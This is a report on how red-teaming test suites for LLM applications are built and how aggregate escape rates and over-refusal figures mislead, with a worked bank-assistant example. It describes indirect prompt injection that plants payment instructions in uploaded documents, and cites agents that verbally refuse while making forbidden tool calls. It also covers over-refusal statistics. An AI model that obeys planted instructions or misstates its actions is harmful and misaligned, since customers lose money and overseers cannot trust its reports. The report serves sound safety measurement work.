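# Red-teaming test suites and aggregate safety metrics for LLM applications

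## What a red-teaming test suite is and what an escape rate counts

Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. It came to artificial intelligence from computer security. For a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, red teaming mostly means writing inputs that try to make the model do something the developer has forbidden, such as give instructions for a crime, reveal a stranger's personal data or make an unauthorised payment. Many teams that build products on these models now keep a collection of such inputs, run it against each version of the product, and report the share that succeeded as a single percentage.

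Reporting red-teaming results as percentages is fairly recent. Red teaming used to produce mainly descriptions of weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces numbers, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

### From model to application

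A model on its own takes in text and returns text, but few customers use one directly. They use an LLM application, which is a product with a model inside it. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything, including what role to play, which tools it has and what to refuse. A knowledge base supplies documents, such as a company's help pages, which the application searches and passes to the model along with the user's question. Guardrails are separate filters that block or alter dangerous-looking text in the input and output. Some applications also give the model tools, which are functions it can call to look up a record or send a payment, for example. A model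 that works through a task by calling tools is an agent.

Each part can make the product safer or less safe than the model alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), cites earlier findings that adding document retrieval or making small changes to a system prompt can make a model less safe. Guardrails can make the product safer. A post on Microsoft's developer blog describes a document-search application run on each of three small models from 2024, with attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model with the 0% rate sat behind a content filter that stopped many of the attacks before they reached it, so that rate is a result for the model and the filter together. The post's author expected the model to do as well without the filter but did not measure this.

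*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, describes the system prompt as the main control that product teams have. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested how much it matters for agents. They ran six models in six regulated fields, including finance, and changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt. One version told the model to check that each action was authorised, another encouraged it to call tools freely, and a third added nothing. Across these versions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and by 57 for the least stable. A model's safety score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of its safety under another.

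Even if a model behaves identically in two products, the standard it has to meet may differ. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) contrast an assistant for novelists, which may need to discuss crime and violence, with a maths tutor for children, which does not, in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. In IMDA's banking example, an employee may properly use an internal chatbot to see several customers' identity numbers and balances, but the same answer on the bank's public website would be a serious breach. Wang and colleagues also point out that a safe model can become dangerous once it can execute code or make payments.

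### Discovery and measurement

People use the term "red teaming" loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and found significant questions about what the term meant. It also warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The confusion arises partly because the term covers two jobs.

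One purpose of red teaming is to discover failures that nobody had anticipated. Testers get a broad brief and try whatever occurs to them, often over long conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as a measurement problem, values this work for its unexpected findings, but notes that nobody knows how difficult the attempts were or how much they covered until afterwards. Twelve successful attempts in a week may therefore reflect a weak product or a gifted tester.

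The other job is measurement, which requires a test suite. A test suite is a collection of hostile inputs, each with a rule for deciding whether the application failed. IMDA likens this kind of testing to an exam with an answer sheet and recommends it for "known knowns", the risks and attack techniques that a team can already name. Because the inputs stay the same, a team can run the same tests on last month's version and this month's. But a suite contains only attacks that somebody has thought of, which is why IMDA wants open-ended red teaming alongside it, and why teams often turn failures found by exploration into new tests.

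A suite needs many prompts to detect very rare failures, even when their type is known. If each test independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is 0.9999ⁿ. Detecting this 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence therefore takes around 92,000 prompts per risk category. IMDA's estimate of roughly 10,000 is too low, because it leaves about a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

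Automated tools now make the two jobs harder to tell apart. In one trial that IMDA describes, a testing company attacked Changi Airport's customer chatbot with software that rewrote its attacks in response to the chatbot's replies. These are adaptive attacks, developed against the particular system under test. A static suite consists of attacks written before the system existed, which do not change in response to it. Both methods produce a percentage, but the set of attacks behind the adaptive percentage is not fixed.

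### A bank's assistant and 1,000 attacks

In an invented example, a retail bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website and app. The assistant answers questions, searches the bank's help pages and reads documents that customers upload. For logged-in customers, it can also call tools that show a balance, freeze a card or start a transfer. Before launch, the bank runs a suite of 1,000 attacks in five categories.

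| Category | What counts as an escape | Tests | Escapes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful content | The reply assists violence, crime or self-harm | 600 | 3 |
| Improper financial advice | The reply gives personal investment or borrowing advice that the bank has ruled out | 200 | 4 |
| System-prompt leakage | The reply reveals the assistant's hidden instructions | 120 | 3 |
| Disclosure of other customers' data | The reply contains another customer's details | 60 | 6 |
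| Unauthorised account actions triggered by injected text | The assistant acts on an account because of instructions planted in something it read | 20 | 8 |
| **Whole suite** | | **1,000** | **24** |

Most of these categories follow from the product. GovTech's own suite, as Goh and colleagues describe it, tests separately for unqualified financial, legal and medical advice, so that a team can leave out the tests that don't apply. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medicine, so its team can leave out the medical test. Leaking the system prompt can be more serious than it looks, because system prompts sometimes contain filtering rules or even credentials. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises developers to assume that no part of the prompt will stay private, and to enforce any important rules outside the model.

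The last category is agent hijacking, which many papers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker tries to make the assistant follow instructions he has placed in data it will read, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file, rather than sending them to it directly.

Twenty-four escapes in 1,000 tests give an aggregate rate, one rate over all categories together, of 2.4%.

### One test from input to verdict

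In one test from the hijacking category, the testing software logs in as a fictitious customer, uploads a document with planted instructions to move money, and asks for a summary. An input guardrail scans the request and perhaps the document. If it blocks them, the test ends and the attack has failed.

Otherwise the application combines the system prompt, the request and the document into one stretch of text and sends it to the model. The model may summarise the document and ignore the planted instructions, refuse, or issue a tool call that starts a transfer. In a well-designed product, ordinary software then checks whether the customer's own request permits the payment. If the check passes, the money moves. The model also writes a reply, which an output guardrail scans before the customer sees it. Finally, a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, compares what happened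 with the test's rule and records whether there was an escape.

The judge needs to see the actions as well as the reply. In 17,420 runs with simulated tools, Cartagena and Teixeira repeatedly found models refusing in words while making the forbidden call. One model told the user that it had to follow data-protection protocols and, in the same exchange, queried clinical records and exported a document. Even with the system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times, across all six models. A judge reading only the text could have marked every case as a success for the defence. Goh and colleagues test applications as black boxes, purely through their replies, which could miss such cases. Their approach suits a chatbot that only produces text, but the record for the bank's assistant has to include tool calls and their results.

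Cartagena and Teixeira counted a forbidden call as a failure even when an enforcement layer blocked it. In this report, an escape is a forbidden output or action that gets past every safeguard, so a blocked transfer does not count. The bank should still log blocked transfers, because an assistant that keeps attempting them depends entirely on the check that stops them. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, blocking had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

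### What the rate counts

The escape rate is the number of tests that end in an escape, divided by the number of tests run. Most papers call it the attack success rate, or ASR. Some teams report its complement, as Goh and colleagues do with their "safety score", the share of safe responses. The bank's assistant would score 97.6% on that measure. Both figures depend on the judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong.

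All 1,000 tests were attacks, whereas nearly all real customers want to check their balance. The 2.4% is therefore not the chance that something goes wrong when a customer uses the assistant. The documentation for Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, which automates such testing, lists among the tool's limitations that its runs represent only adversarial users and that its data are synthetic.

An escape rate holds only for a particular threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and how often they can try. GovTech aimed its tests at simple or common attacks that "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user" might attempt. A low rate on such a suite is useful, but it is little evidence that the application would resist a patient professional. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They add that a poor score need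 not rule out deployment, since measures outside the tested application, such as requiring users to log in, may keep most attackers away.

### Over-refusal

An assistant that refuses every request has an escape rate of zero but is useless. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when a customer asks how to kill a standing order and the assistant responds with a warning about violence. To detect it, a team needs a second set of tests made up of legitimate requests, and needs to measure the share that the application wrongly refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a medical test, which has to correctly identify healthy people as well as sick ones.

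XSTest, a public collection made for this purpose, contains 250 safe requests that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. Such collections do not fit narrow products well. A bank's assistant may decline a harmless question about cooking because cooking is not its job, so IMDA suggests that developers of specialised applications write their own legitimate requests.

How much the second figure matters is clear from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They put the same requests to 13 models under eight types of system prompt and borrowed a method from psychology, signal detection theory, to separate two things that both change how often a model refuses. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard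 bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The quantity d′ measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures its overall reluctance to refuse. After allowing for other factors, the type of system prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% of the variation in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing (average c of 0.302) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.553).

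With those values, the formulas imply that a model with a d′ of 2.3, close to the averages in the study, refuses about 72% of unsafe requests under the answering prompt and about 80% under the refusing one. Its refusals of safe requests also rise, from about 4% to 7%. Someone who tracked only the escape rate would see an improvement and miss the added refusals of safe requests. The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 because of cost.

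### Who uses the single figure

The most obvious use of an aggregate score is in release decisions. Microsoft calls the attack success rate the "key metric" for a system's exposure to risk and offers a scorecard to help teams decide whether a product is ready to deploy. GovTech's testing service, Litmus, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which the bank's assistant would easily clear, although IMDA adds that in high-stakes cases even one failure calls for investigation, whatever the overall score. The tool that accompanies IMDA's guidelines condenses the results further. Its documentation, AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, shows a test run ending in a letter grade from A to E.

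Using the escape rate for a regression check, which tests whether a change has made the product worse, requires only the same suite and the same judge before and after the change. IMDA recommends that a new version be at least as safe as the previous one, and GovTech has connected Litmus to the automated pipelines that developers use to test and release each code change.

Procurement is a harder case because the buyer is comparing different systems. Microsoft suggests scanning candidate models at the design stage to pick the safest for the intended use, which for most companies means choosing a supplier. Public comparisons rank models for all buyers. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives each model one attack success rate, averaged over all its test cases and four LLM judges. It ranks GLM-5.1 ahead of several closed models and behind only the Claude series.

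## How test suites are built: design documents and field reports

The people who build a test suite determine much of its escape rate before they run the first attack. They decide what kind of attacker to imagine, which harms to list, how many tests each harm gets, who writes the attacks and what counts as a failure.

Three well-documented suites made these choices differently. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to provide a common standard for comparing attacks on models, after finding at least nine separate test set-ups in earlier papers. Its results are now out of date, but later suites have reused its contents. Goh and colleagues built their suite to test GovTech's chatbots before public release. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, tests models with requests that bear on national security and public safety.

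| | HarmBench | GovTech pilot | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tests | 510 behaviours | 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 variants | 1,010 prompts |
| Categories | 7 types of harm | 12 risks in 3 groups | 10 subcategories in 3 domains |
| Source | Researchers, using AI companies' usage policies | In-house team, plus attack templates | Professional red teamers |
| Judge | A trained classifier | A model that looks for refusals | Three models, answering 4 to 7 yes/no questions per prompt |
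| Harmless counterparts | None | None | One per hostile prompt |
| Held-out tests | 410 behaviours, public but barred from tuning | Whole suite internal | 510 unpublished prompts |

### The threat model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. It describes each finding by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The team starts with the impact an attack could have and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, an approach the paper recommends.

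For the bank's assistant, one such impact is money leaving an account without the customer's consent. Working backwards, the team would ask what the assistant reads that an outsider could have written, and would soon identify uploaded documents. A team that started from a list of known jailbreaks (prompts crafted to make a model ignore its safety training) would test the chat window thoroughly but might never think to test the documents.

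OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) instead works forwards, from planning through reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment and reporting to remediation. Mapping the attack surface means listing every point where someone can reach or influence the application. According to the account of the July draft by NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers then match known types of threat to these points to produce a test plan. In the persistence phase, they check whether a compromise outlasts the chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory.

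Wang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, say a realistic threat model has to specify whether the user or a third party is hostile, how many attackers there are, what computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep trying. Unlimited attempts are unrealistic against a hosted product, because the company can ban the account. They also want long conversations to take priority over single messages, since models hardened against single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks made over a conversation. HarmBench, the GovTech pilot and FORTRESS all test single messages, so a low score on any of them doesn't show whether a model has that weakness.

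The actor need not be hostile. Microsoft's team has played users who are grieving or thinking of self-harm to see how a chatbot answers them. A suite made up only of attacks cannot find failures in these conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an ordinary user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked to extract it.

### Choosing the categories

GovTech's method for choosing categories starts with a long list of risks from public catalogues and applicable law. The team then asks how each risk would appear in the organisation's own products and whether the organisation could tolerate it. A maker of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful content but cannot accept wrong technical answers, while the maker of a companion chatbot can tolerate occasional factual errors but not hatred towards its users. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff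 then check the list for gaps.

Goh and colleagues also try to keep their list of risks short. They prefer concrete, present-day harms to abstract ones such as existential risk, and they separate two risks only if the organisation would respond to them differently. For example, their taxonomy has two levels of hateful content, because a discriminatory remark may warrant a warning while a call for violence may warrant an immediate ban. They borrow definitions from the law where they can, and their list of protected groups follows Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act.

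The resulting taxonomy has three groups. Undesirable content covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Specialised advice covers law, finance and medicine, where people may trust a government chatbot more than they should. Political content covers domestic politics, geopolitics and policies on race and religion, because a government chatbot that took sides would damage trust in a neutral public service. All 12 risks concern what a chatbot writes. A bank that copied the list would have no category for leaked customer data or unauthorised payments, the two areas where the example assistant fails most often.

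GovTech tried the framework on two chatbots that it was about to release to the public. The chatbots responded very differently to the same kinds of prompt, which the team attributed to their configurations and contexts. The tests exposed problems early enough for developers to deal with them before launch, and made the people responsible for the chatbots more confident in them. Goh and colleagues published no scores for either chatbot, before or after the fixes, and no record of incidents after release, so the pilot doesn't show whether the added confidence was justified. It is still decent evidence that a small team can run such tests and use them to find faults.

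Other builders took their categories from existing rules. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote behaviours that would violate them. Knight and colleagues based FORTRESS's categories on United States and international law, but left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they could not define an objective threshold for automated scoring. Teams without time to develop their own categories can start from a ready-made list, such as the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of that list in September.

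All these lists contain harms that somebody had already named. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 look for new forms of familiar risks. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

Two of Microsoft's cases illustrate what test suites can miss. In one, the red team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish, a harm for which no benchmark existed. In the other, an AI video-processing service had a long-known type of security hole because one of its ordinary software components was out of date. No collection of hostile prompts would have revealed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give few success rates and chose which cases to publish, so the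 report is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

### How many tests, and who writes them

Test counts per category are often very uneven. The public half of FORTRESS has 87 prompts on terrorism and 9 on illegal weapons. Goh and colleagues accept some unevenness because it may reflect how common or serious a risk is, but they warn against too much. They also advise starting small and keeping the suite manageable for people who may need to review it by hand.

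Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent have large effects that a small sample can detect. That reasoning holds for testing whether an agent can process a refund, but not for detecting very rare failures.

Dividing a test suite by both harm and technique leaves few prompts for each combination, even when the suite is large. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 prompts that Scale AI uses to test models for cyber misuse. The set covers eight attacker capabilities and 20 tactics, so if the prompts were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than 12.

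For FORTRESS, experienced red teamers spent about four weeks in the spring of 2025 attacking then-current models, then turned their findings into single prompts, each reviewed by another expert. This method has a known bias against the models attacked during drafting, because the prompts are fitted to those models' weaknesses. Knight and colleagues therefore drew about a fifth of the prompts from attacks on each of four developers' models, and the rest from attacks on other developers' models. They also found that open models left out of the drafting scored in the same range as the others. That is mildly reassuring, though nobody knows how those models would have scored on prompts written for them.

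Machine-generated suites are cheaper, but they can also be skewed by how scenarios are selected. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a suite for agents that use workplace software, started with 1,731 draft scenarios, most of them generated by a small language model. A scenario entered the active pool only if an attack had at least partly succeeded in trial runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can be vulnerable to attacks that fail on smaller ones, such as encoded instructions that the smaller models can't decode. A filter of this kind would discard those scenarios.

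Public competitions such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena crowdsource their attacks. Goh and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic source, but privacy rules often make them unavailable.

### Variation by attack and language

HarmBench keeps the harm separate from the attack. Its list says only what a model must not do, and an attack method then turns each entry into actual inputs. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*, the attack success rate is

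ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where *x₁* to *x_N* are the inputs that *g* produces, and *c* is 1 if the classifier finds the behaviour in the model's response and 0 if it doesn't. The notation makes plain that a model has no single rate of its own. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found no attack that always worked and no defence that always held.

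GovTech used templates of known attack patterns to turn 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each. The team tested the two sets separately, which showed how much the added difficulty changed the scores. The variants of a prompt are not independent tests, because a chatbot that refuses a request in one form is more likely to refuse it in another. The larger set therefore provides less evidence about rare failures than 33,600 independent tests would.

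Simple attacks sometimes deserve priority over elaborate ones. Microsoft's red team found that simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as those that an algorithm derives from a model's internal calculations, and sometimes better. Real attackers seldom have access to those internals. The form of the input can matter more than the attack's sophistication. In one Microsoft test, a model that accepts both images and text often complied with illegal requests when the instructions were inside an image. It usually refused such requests in text, so a text-only suite would have given it a good score.

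Language is another source of variation. Goh and colleagues include prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, because models trained mainly on Western text may miss local slang and sensitivities. But Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, which received safety training only in English, refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

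### The rule for a failure

A test needs a rule that different people would apply in the same way. In its guide, Anthropic asks for tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. *AgentRedBench* comes close to this by giving each attack a concrete target, such as a particular address or piece of text, so the judge only has to check whether it appeared.

Harmful writing can rarely be identified by a clear-cut test. GovTech used refusal as a deliberately strict stand-in for safety. If a customer mentions self-harm to a refund chatbot and gets a kind, sensible reply, a general safety filter would pass it. But the organisation may want the chatbot to avoid the subject, and an automated judge that looks for refusals would mark the reply as a failure. Goh and colleagues tell teams to check any such judge against human verdicts.

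Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on three kinds of difficult response: those in which the model refused and then complied anyway, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many classifiers from earlier papers did poorly on these. They also found that changing the maximum response length could change the success rate by up to 30% under keyword matching, which was common at the time, so they fixed the maximum at 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

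FORTRESS has a separate marking scheme for each prompt. The prompt's author wrote four to seven yes/no questions about whether the response contains specific, usable help. Three models from different companies answer every question, and the majority decides. The percentage of "yes" answers is the response's harm score, and the average over all prompts is the model's average risk score. The panel agreed with human markers about 89% of the time.

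This risk score runs from 0 to 100 like an escape rate, but it reflects both how often a model complies and how much harmful detail it gives. A model could score 20 by complying fully with a fifth of the prompts or by giving a fifth of the harmful detail every time. In small categories, a few answers can also change the score substantially. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.57 on illegal weapons, which has only nine prompts, so that score amounts to one or two "yes" answers in all.

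Oathout and colleagues grade severity with two separate scores, one for what the user asked for and one for how much closer the response brought him to causing harm. Graders score the request before they see the response, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent. If the model provides a working scanner for software flaws, the finding is medium-level if the user wanted to check his own code and critical if he named a victim. Few suites grade severity in this much detail. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or solely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

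### Harmless counterparts

FORTRESS pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, one hostile prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery that adds modern security and a way around it, and the harmless prompt asks for an account of the robbery. A model's over-refusal score is the share of these harmless prompts that it refuses.

Across 26 models, mostly from the year to spring 2025, those with lower risk scores tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.4% and had a risk score of 66.3. DeepSeek-R1 was the most extreme, with a refusal rate of 0.6% and a risk score of 78.1. A buyer who saw only the risk scores would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which might refuse too many legitimate questions if the buyer runs a helpdesk for chemistry teachers.

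Lower risk does not always come with more over-refusal. On Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 does better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, with a risk score of 27.6 against 38.0 and over-refusal of 2.5% against 4.5%. Safeguards can evidently get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as stricter. Among models released in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6. None is clearly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now at 13.0, although the best score on the leaderboard has fallen to 5.8.

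Some providers' filters block a prompt before it reaches the model. On the leaderboard, Scale AI gives a blocked attack a harm score of 0, which is reasonable, but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. This weakens the pairing of the two measures, because a provider that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both. A block and a refusal are the same to a customer, so a team testing an LLM application should count blocked harmless prompts as refusals.

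Oathout and colleagues write four versions of a topic instead of a pair, each riskier than the last, and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. Anthropic's guide gives the general reason for testing both sides: "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization".

### Public and held-out tests

If developers can see every test, they can tune their product until it passes, even if it is no safer. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, warned in 2024 that attackers and defenders would put its metrics under "considerable optimization pressure". They reserved 410 of its 510 behaviours for testing and said nobody should tune attacks or defences on them. But they published the 410, so the rule depends on developers choosing to follow it and on web pages with the test set staying out of training data. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still recommends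 HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, though a score on the same behaviours after such training would be little evidence of safety.

Keeping tests secret is safer, but a private set is useful for comparison only if it is as hard as the public one. The private half of FORTRESS may be easier. The 2025 paper gives scores on the 500 public prompts, while the leaderboard gives scores on the public and private prompts together. Lower scores are better, and all three models score lower on the leaderboard than in the paper: DeepSeek-R1 goes from 78.1 to 74.4, GPT-4o from 50.3 to 47.2, and o1 from 21.7 to 19.4. If Scale AI scored both in the same way, DeepSeek-R1 must have averaged about 71 on the private half, so that half was easier for it. A later model that had memorized the public prompts would do better on those, but the easier private half would hide part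 of the difference.

### Scores and harm in use

Design documents are good evidence of what a suite's builders chose and which harms they covered, but they cannot establish that a lower score means less harm once people use the product. Establishing that would require comparing scores with incident records across many products, and none of the three suites came with such a comparison. Yu and colleagues similarly note that halving a toxicity benchmark score need not halve the actual harm.

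*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) traces benchmarks' contradictory conclusions about agents to differences in which risks they cover and how they measure them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites earlier work in which many safety scores rose with general capability, so a better score may partly reflect a more capable model.

One modest improvement is to weight failures by how often people raise each subject. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations on that topic. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts in a benchmark and 84.8% of sexual ones. These topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of a large sample of real chats, respectively. The calculation gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 conversations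 and about one unrefused sexual request in 110. Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their inputs. Weighting by topic frequency turns a sevenfold difference in failure rate into an eight-hundredfold difference in exposure. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that a model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, and it leaves out how much worse a bad answer about self-harm can be.

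### From found failures to regression tests

A suite keeps growing after its first release, mostly with attacks that have worked. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides the work into exploration, in which people or programs search for failures, and consolidation, in which the team turns some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests. OWASP's manual describes the same cycle. In NeuralTrust's account, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a means of detecting it and adds the attack to the tests that run on every code change. In Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a guide to automated testing, the team that owned a live incident writes a test for it, and the test stays in the suite.

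People should review candidate failures before they are added to a test suite. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated judges flagged 312 candidate failures, of which human reviewers confirmed only 19.

Regression tests are valuable because a new model, a rewritten prompt or a fix for another problem can reopen an old vulnerability. Microsoft hardened its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that a repair may introduce new risks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises teams to release a new version only if it passes the full regression suite.

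A team can misread the pass rate as a measure of safety. According to Anthropic's guide, a regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time, and tests "graduate" into it once a system handles them well, so it consists largely of solved problems. Suppose the bank fixes none of its assistant's original 24 escapes, but over the next year its red team finds 200 new attacks that work, and the developers fix each one and add it to the suite. The aggregate failure rate falls from 24 in 1,000 (2.4%) to 24 in 1,200 (2.0%). But eight of the 20 hijacking attacks still succeed, and the red team may be finding new attacks as easily as before.

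Separate suites avoid this. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one suite for regressions and another for quality, according to Anthropic. The bank could likewise report how many old failures have come back, with a target of zero, and calculate its escape rate only from attacks that the developers have not yet worked on.

Another weakness is that a repair may block only the wording that the red team reported. The automated tester in *CART* (2026) keeps a record of past failures and searches for new forms of them, using each result to choose the next test. For every model with a comparison available, it found more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts, and the gap was widest for agents. Because it focuses on weak spots, the share of its tests that cause a failure can't be compared with a static suite's escape rate, or with its own result on an earlier version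 of the same system.

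## What a single average can hide: the arithmetic

The bank assistant's aggregate rate of 2.4% is an average of five very different category rates, each weighted only by how many tests the bank happened to write for that category.

### The weights inside an aggregate rate

Suppose a suite has *k* categories. Category *i* has *nᵢ* tests, of which *xᵢ* end in an escape, so its escape rate is *pᵢ = xᵢ/nᵢ*. If *N* is the number of tests in the whole suite, the aggregate rate is

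P = (x₁ + … + x_k)/N = Σ (nᵢ/N) pᵢ.

The aggregate rate is therefore an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the tests. The formula has no term for how serious a harm is or how often attackers attempt it.

| Category | Weight | Escape rate | Contribution to the aggregate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful content | 0.60 | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| Improper financial advice | 0.20 | 2% | 0.4 points |
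| System-prompt leakage | 0.12 | 2.5% | 0.3 points |
| Disclosure of other customers' data | 0.06 | 10% | 0.6 points |
| Unauthorised account actions | 0.02 | 40% | 0.8 points |
| **Whole suite** | **1.00** | | **2.4%** |

A category can add no more to the aggregate rate than its own weight. Hijacking makes up 2% of the bank's tests, so going from resisting every hijacking attack to resisting none would change the aggregate by two percentage points. If all 20 attacks succeeded and nothing else changed, the aggregate rate would be 3.6%. The assistant would still give a safe response in 96.4% of tests and clear the 95% pass mark that GovTech's testing service uses by default.

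Stanford AIMS Lab treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds when its goal is drawn from a particular distribution of goals. The distribution in the bank's suite matches an unusual attacker, who aims 60% of his attempts at harmful content and 2% at moving money. A thief would aim all of his attempts at moving money, so the relevant estimate for him is 40%.

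### Lower figures without a safer product

In the bank's next release, escapes fall from 3 to 0 for harmful content, from 4 to 1 for financial advice and from 3 to 1 for prompt leakage. Data disclosure stays at 6. Unauthorised account actions rise from 8 to 10, so half of the hijacking attacks now succeed, up from two-fifths. The total still falls from 24 to 18, which lowers the aggregate rate by a quarter, to 1.8%.

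The aggregate failure rate can also fall without any change to the product. If the bank adds 1,000 harmful-content tests to its original suite and the assistant fails 0.5% of them, as before, the five extra failures bring the aggregate to 29 in 2,000, or 1.45%. This is an easy mistake to make because harmful requests are available in bulk from public collections, while a hijacking test needs a planted document, a fictitious account and a simulated payment system.

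*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran eight attack methods against three models. The attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time on average, as judged by keyword matching. The average fell to 62.1% when it included the same requests sent without any attack.

Losing tests can have the same effect as adding easy ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gave 0.2%. Suppose that 15 of the 20 hijacking tests in the bank's suite time out, and the attack succeeds in two of the other five. If the bank drops the timeouts, it reports 18 escapes in 985 tests, or 1.8%, even though the assistant is as weak as before. A report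 should therefore give the number of tests planned as well as the number completed.

Sometimes the headline average leaves out a whole category. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, scores a model for recognising harmful content on five categories, where higher is better. The overview chart gives the larger version 94.2, which is its average without spam, its weakest category at 57.2. With spam included, the average is 86.8. Leaving out spam also changes a ranking, because the smaller version beats GPT-5.4 by 93.1 to 89.5 without spam but loses by 82.8 to 85.2 with it. The paper reports both averages and says it omitted spam because spam is hard to tell from ordinary shop messages. That is a fair reason to distrust the spam score, but a customer with a spam problem would still want to see it.

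### Better in every category, worse overall

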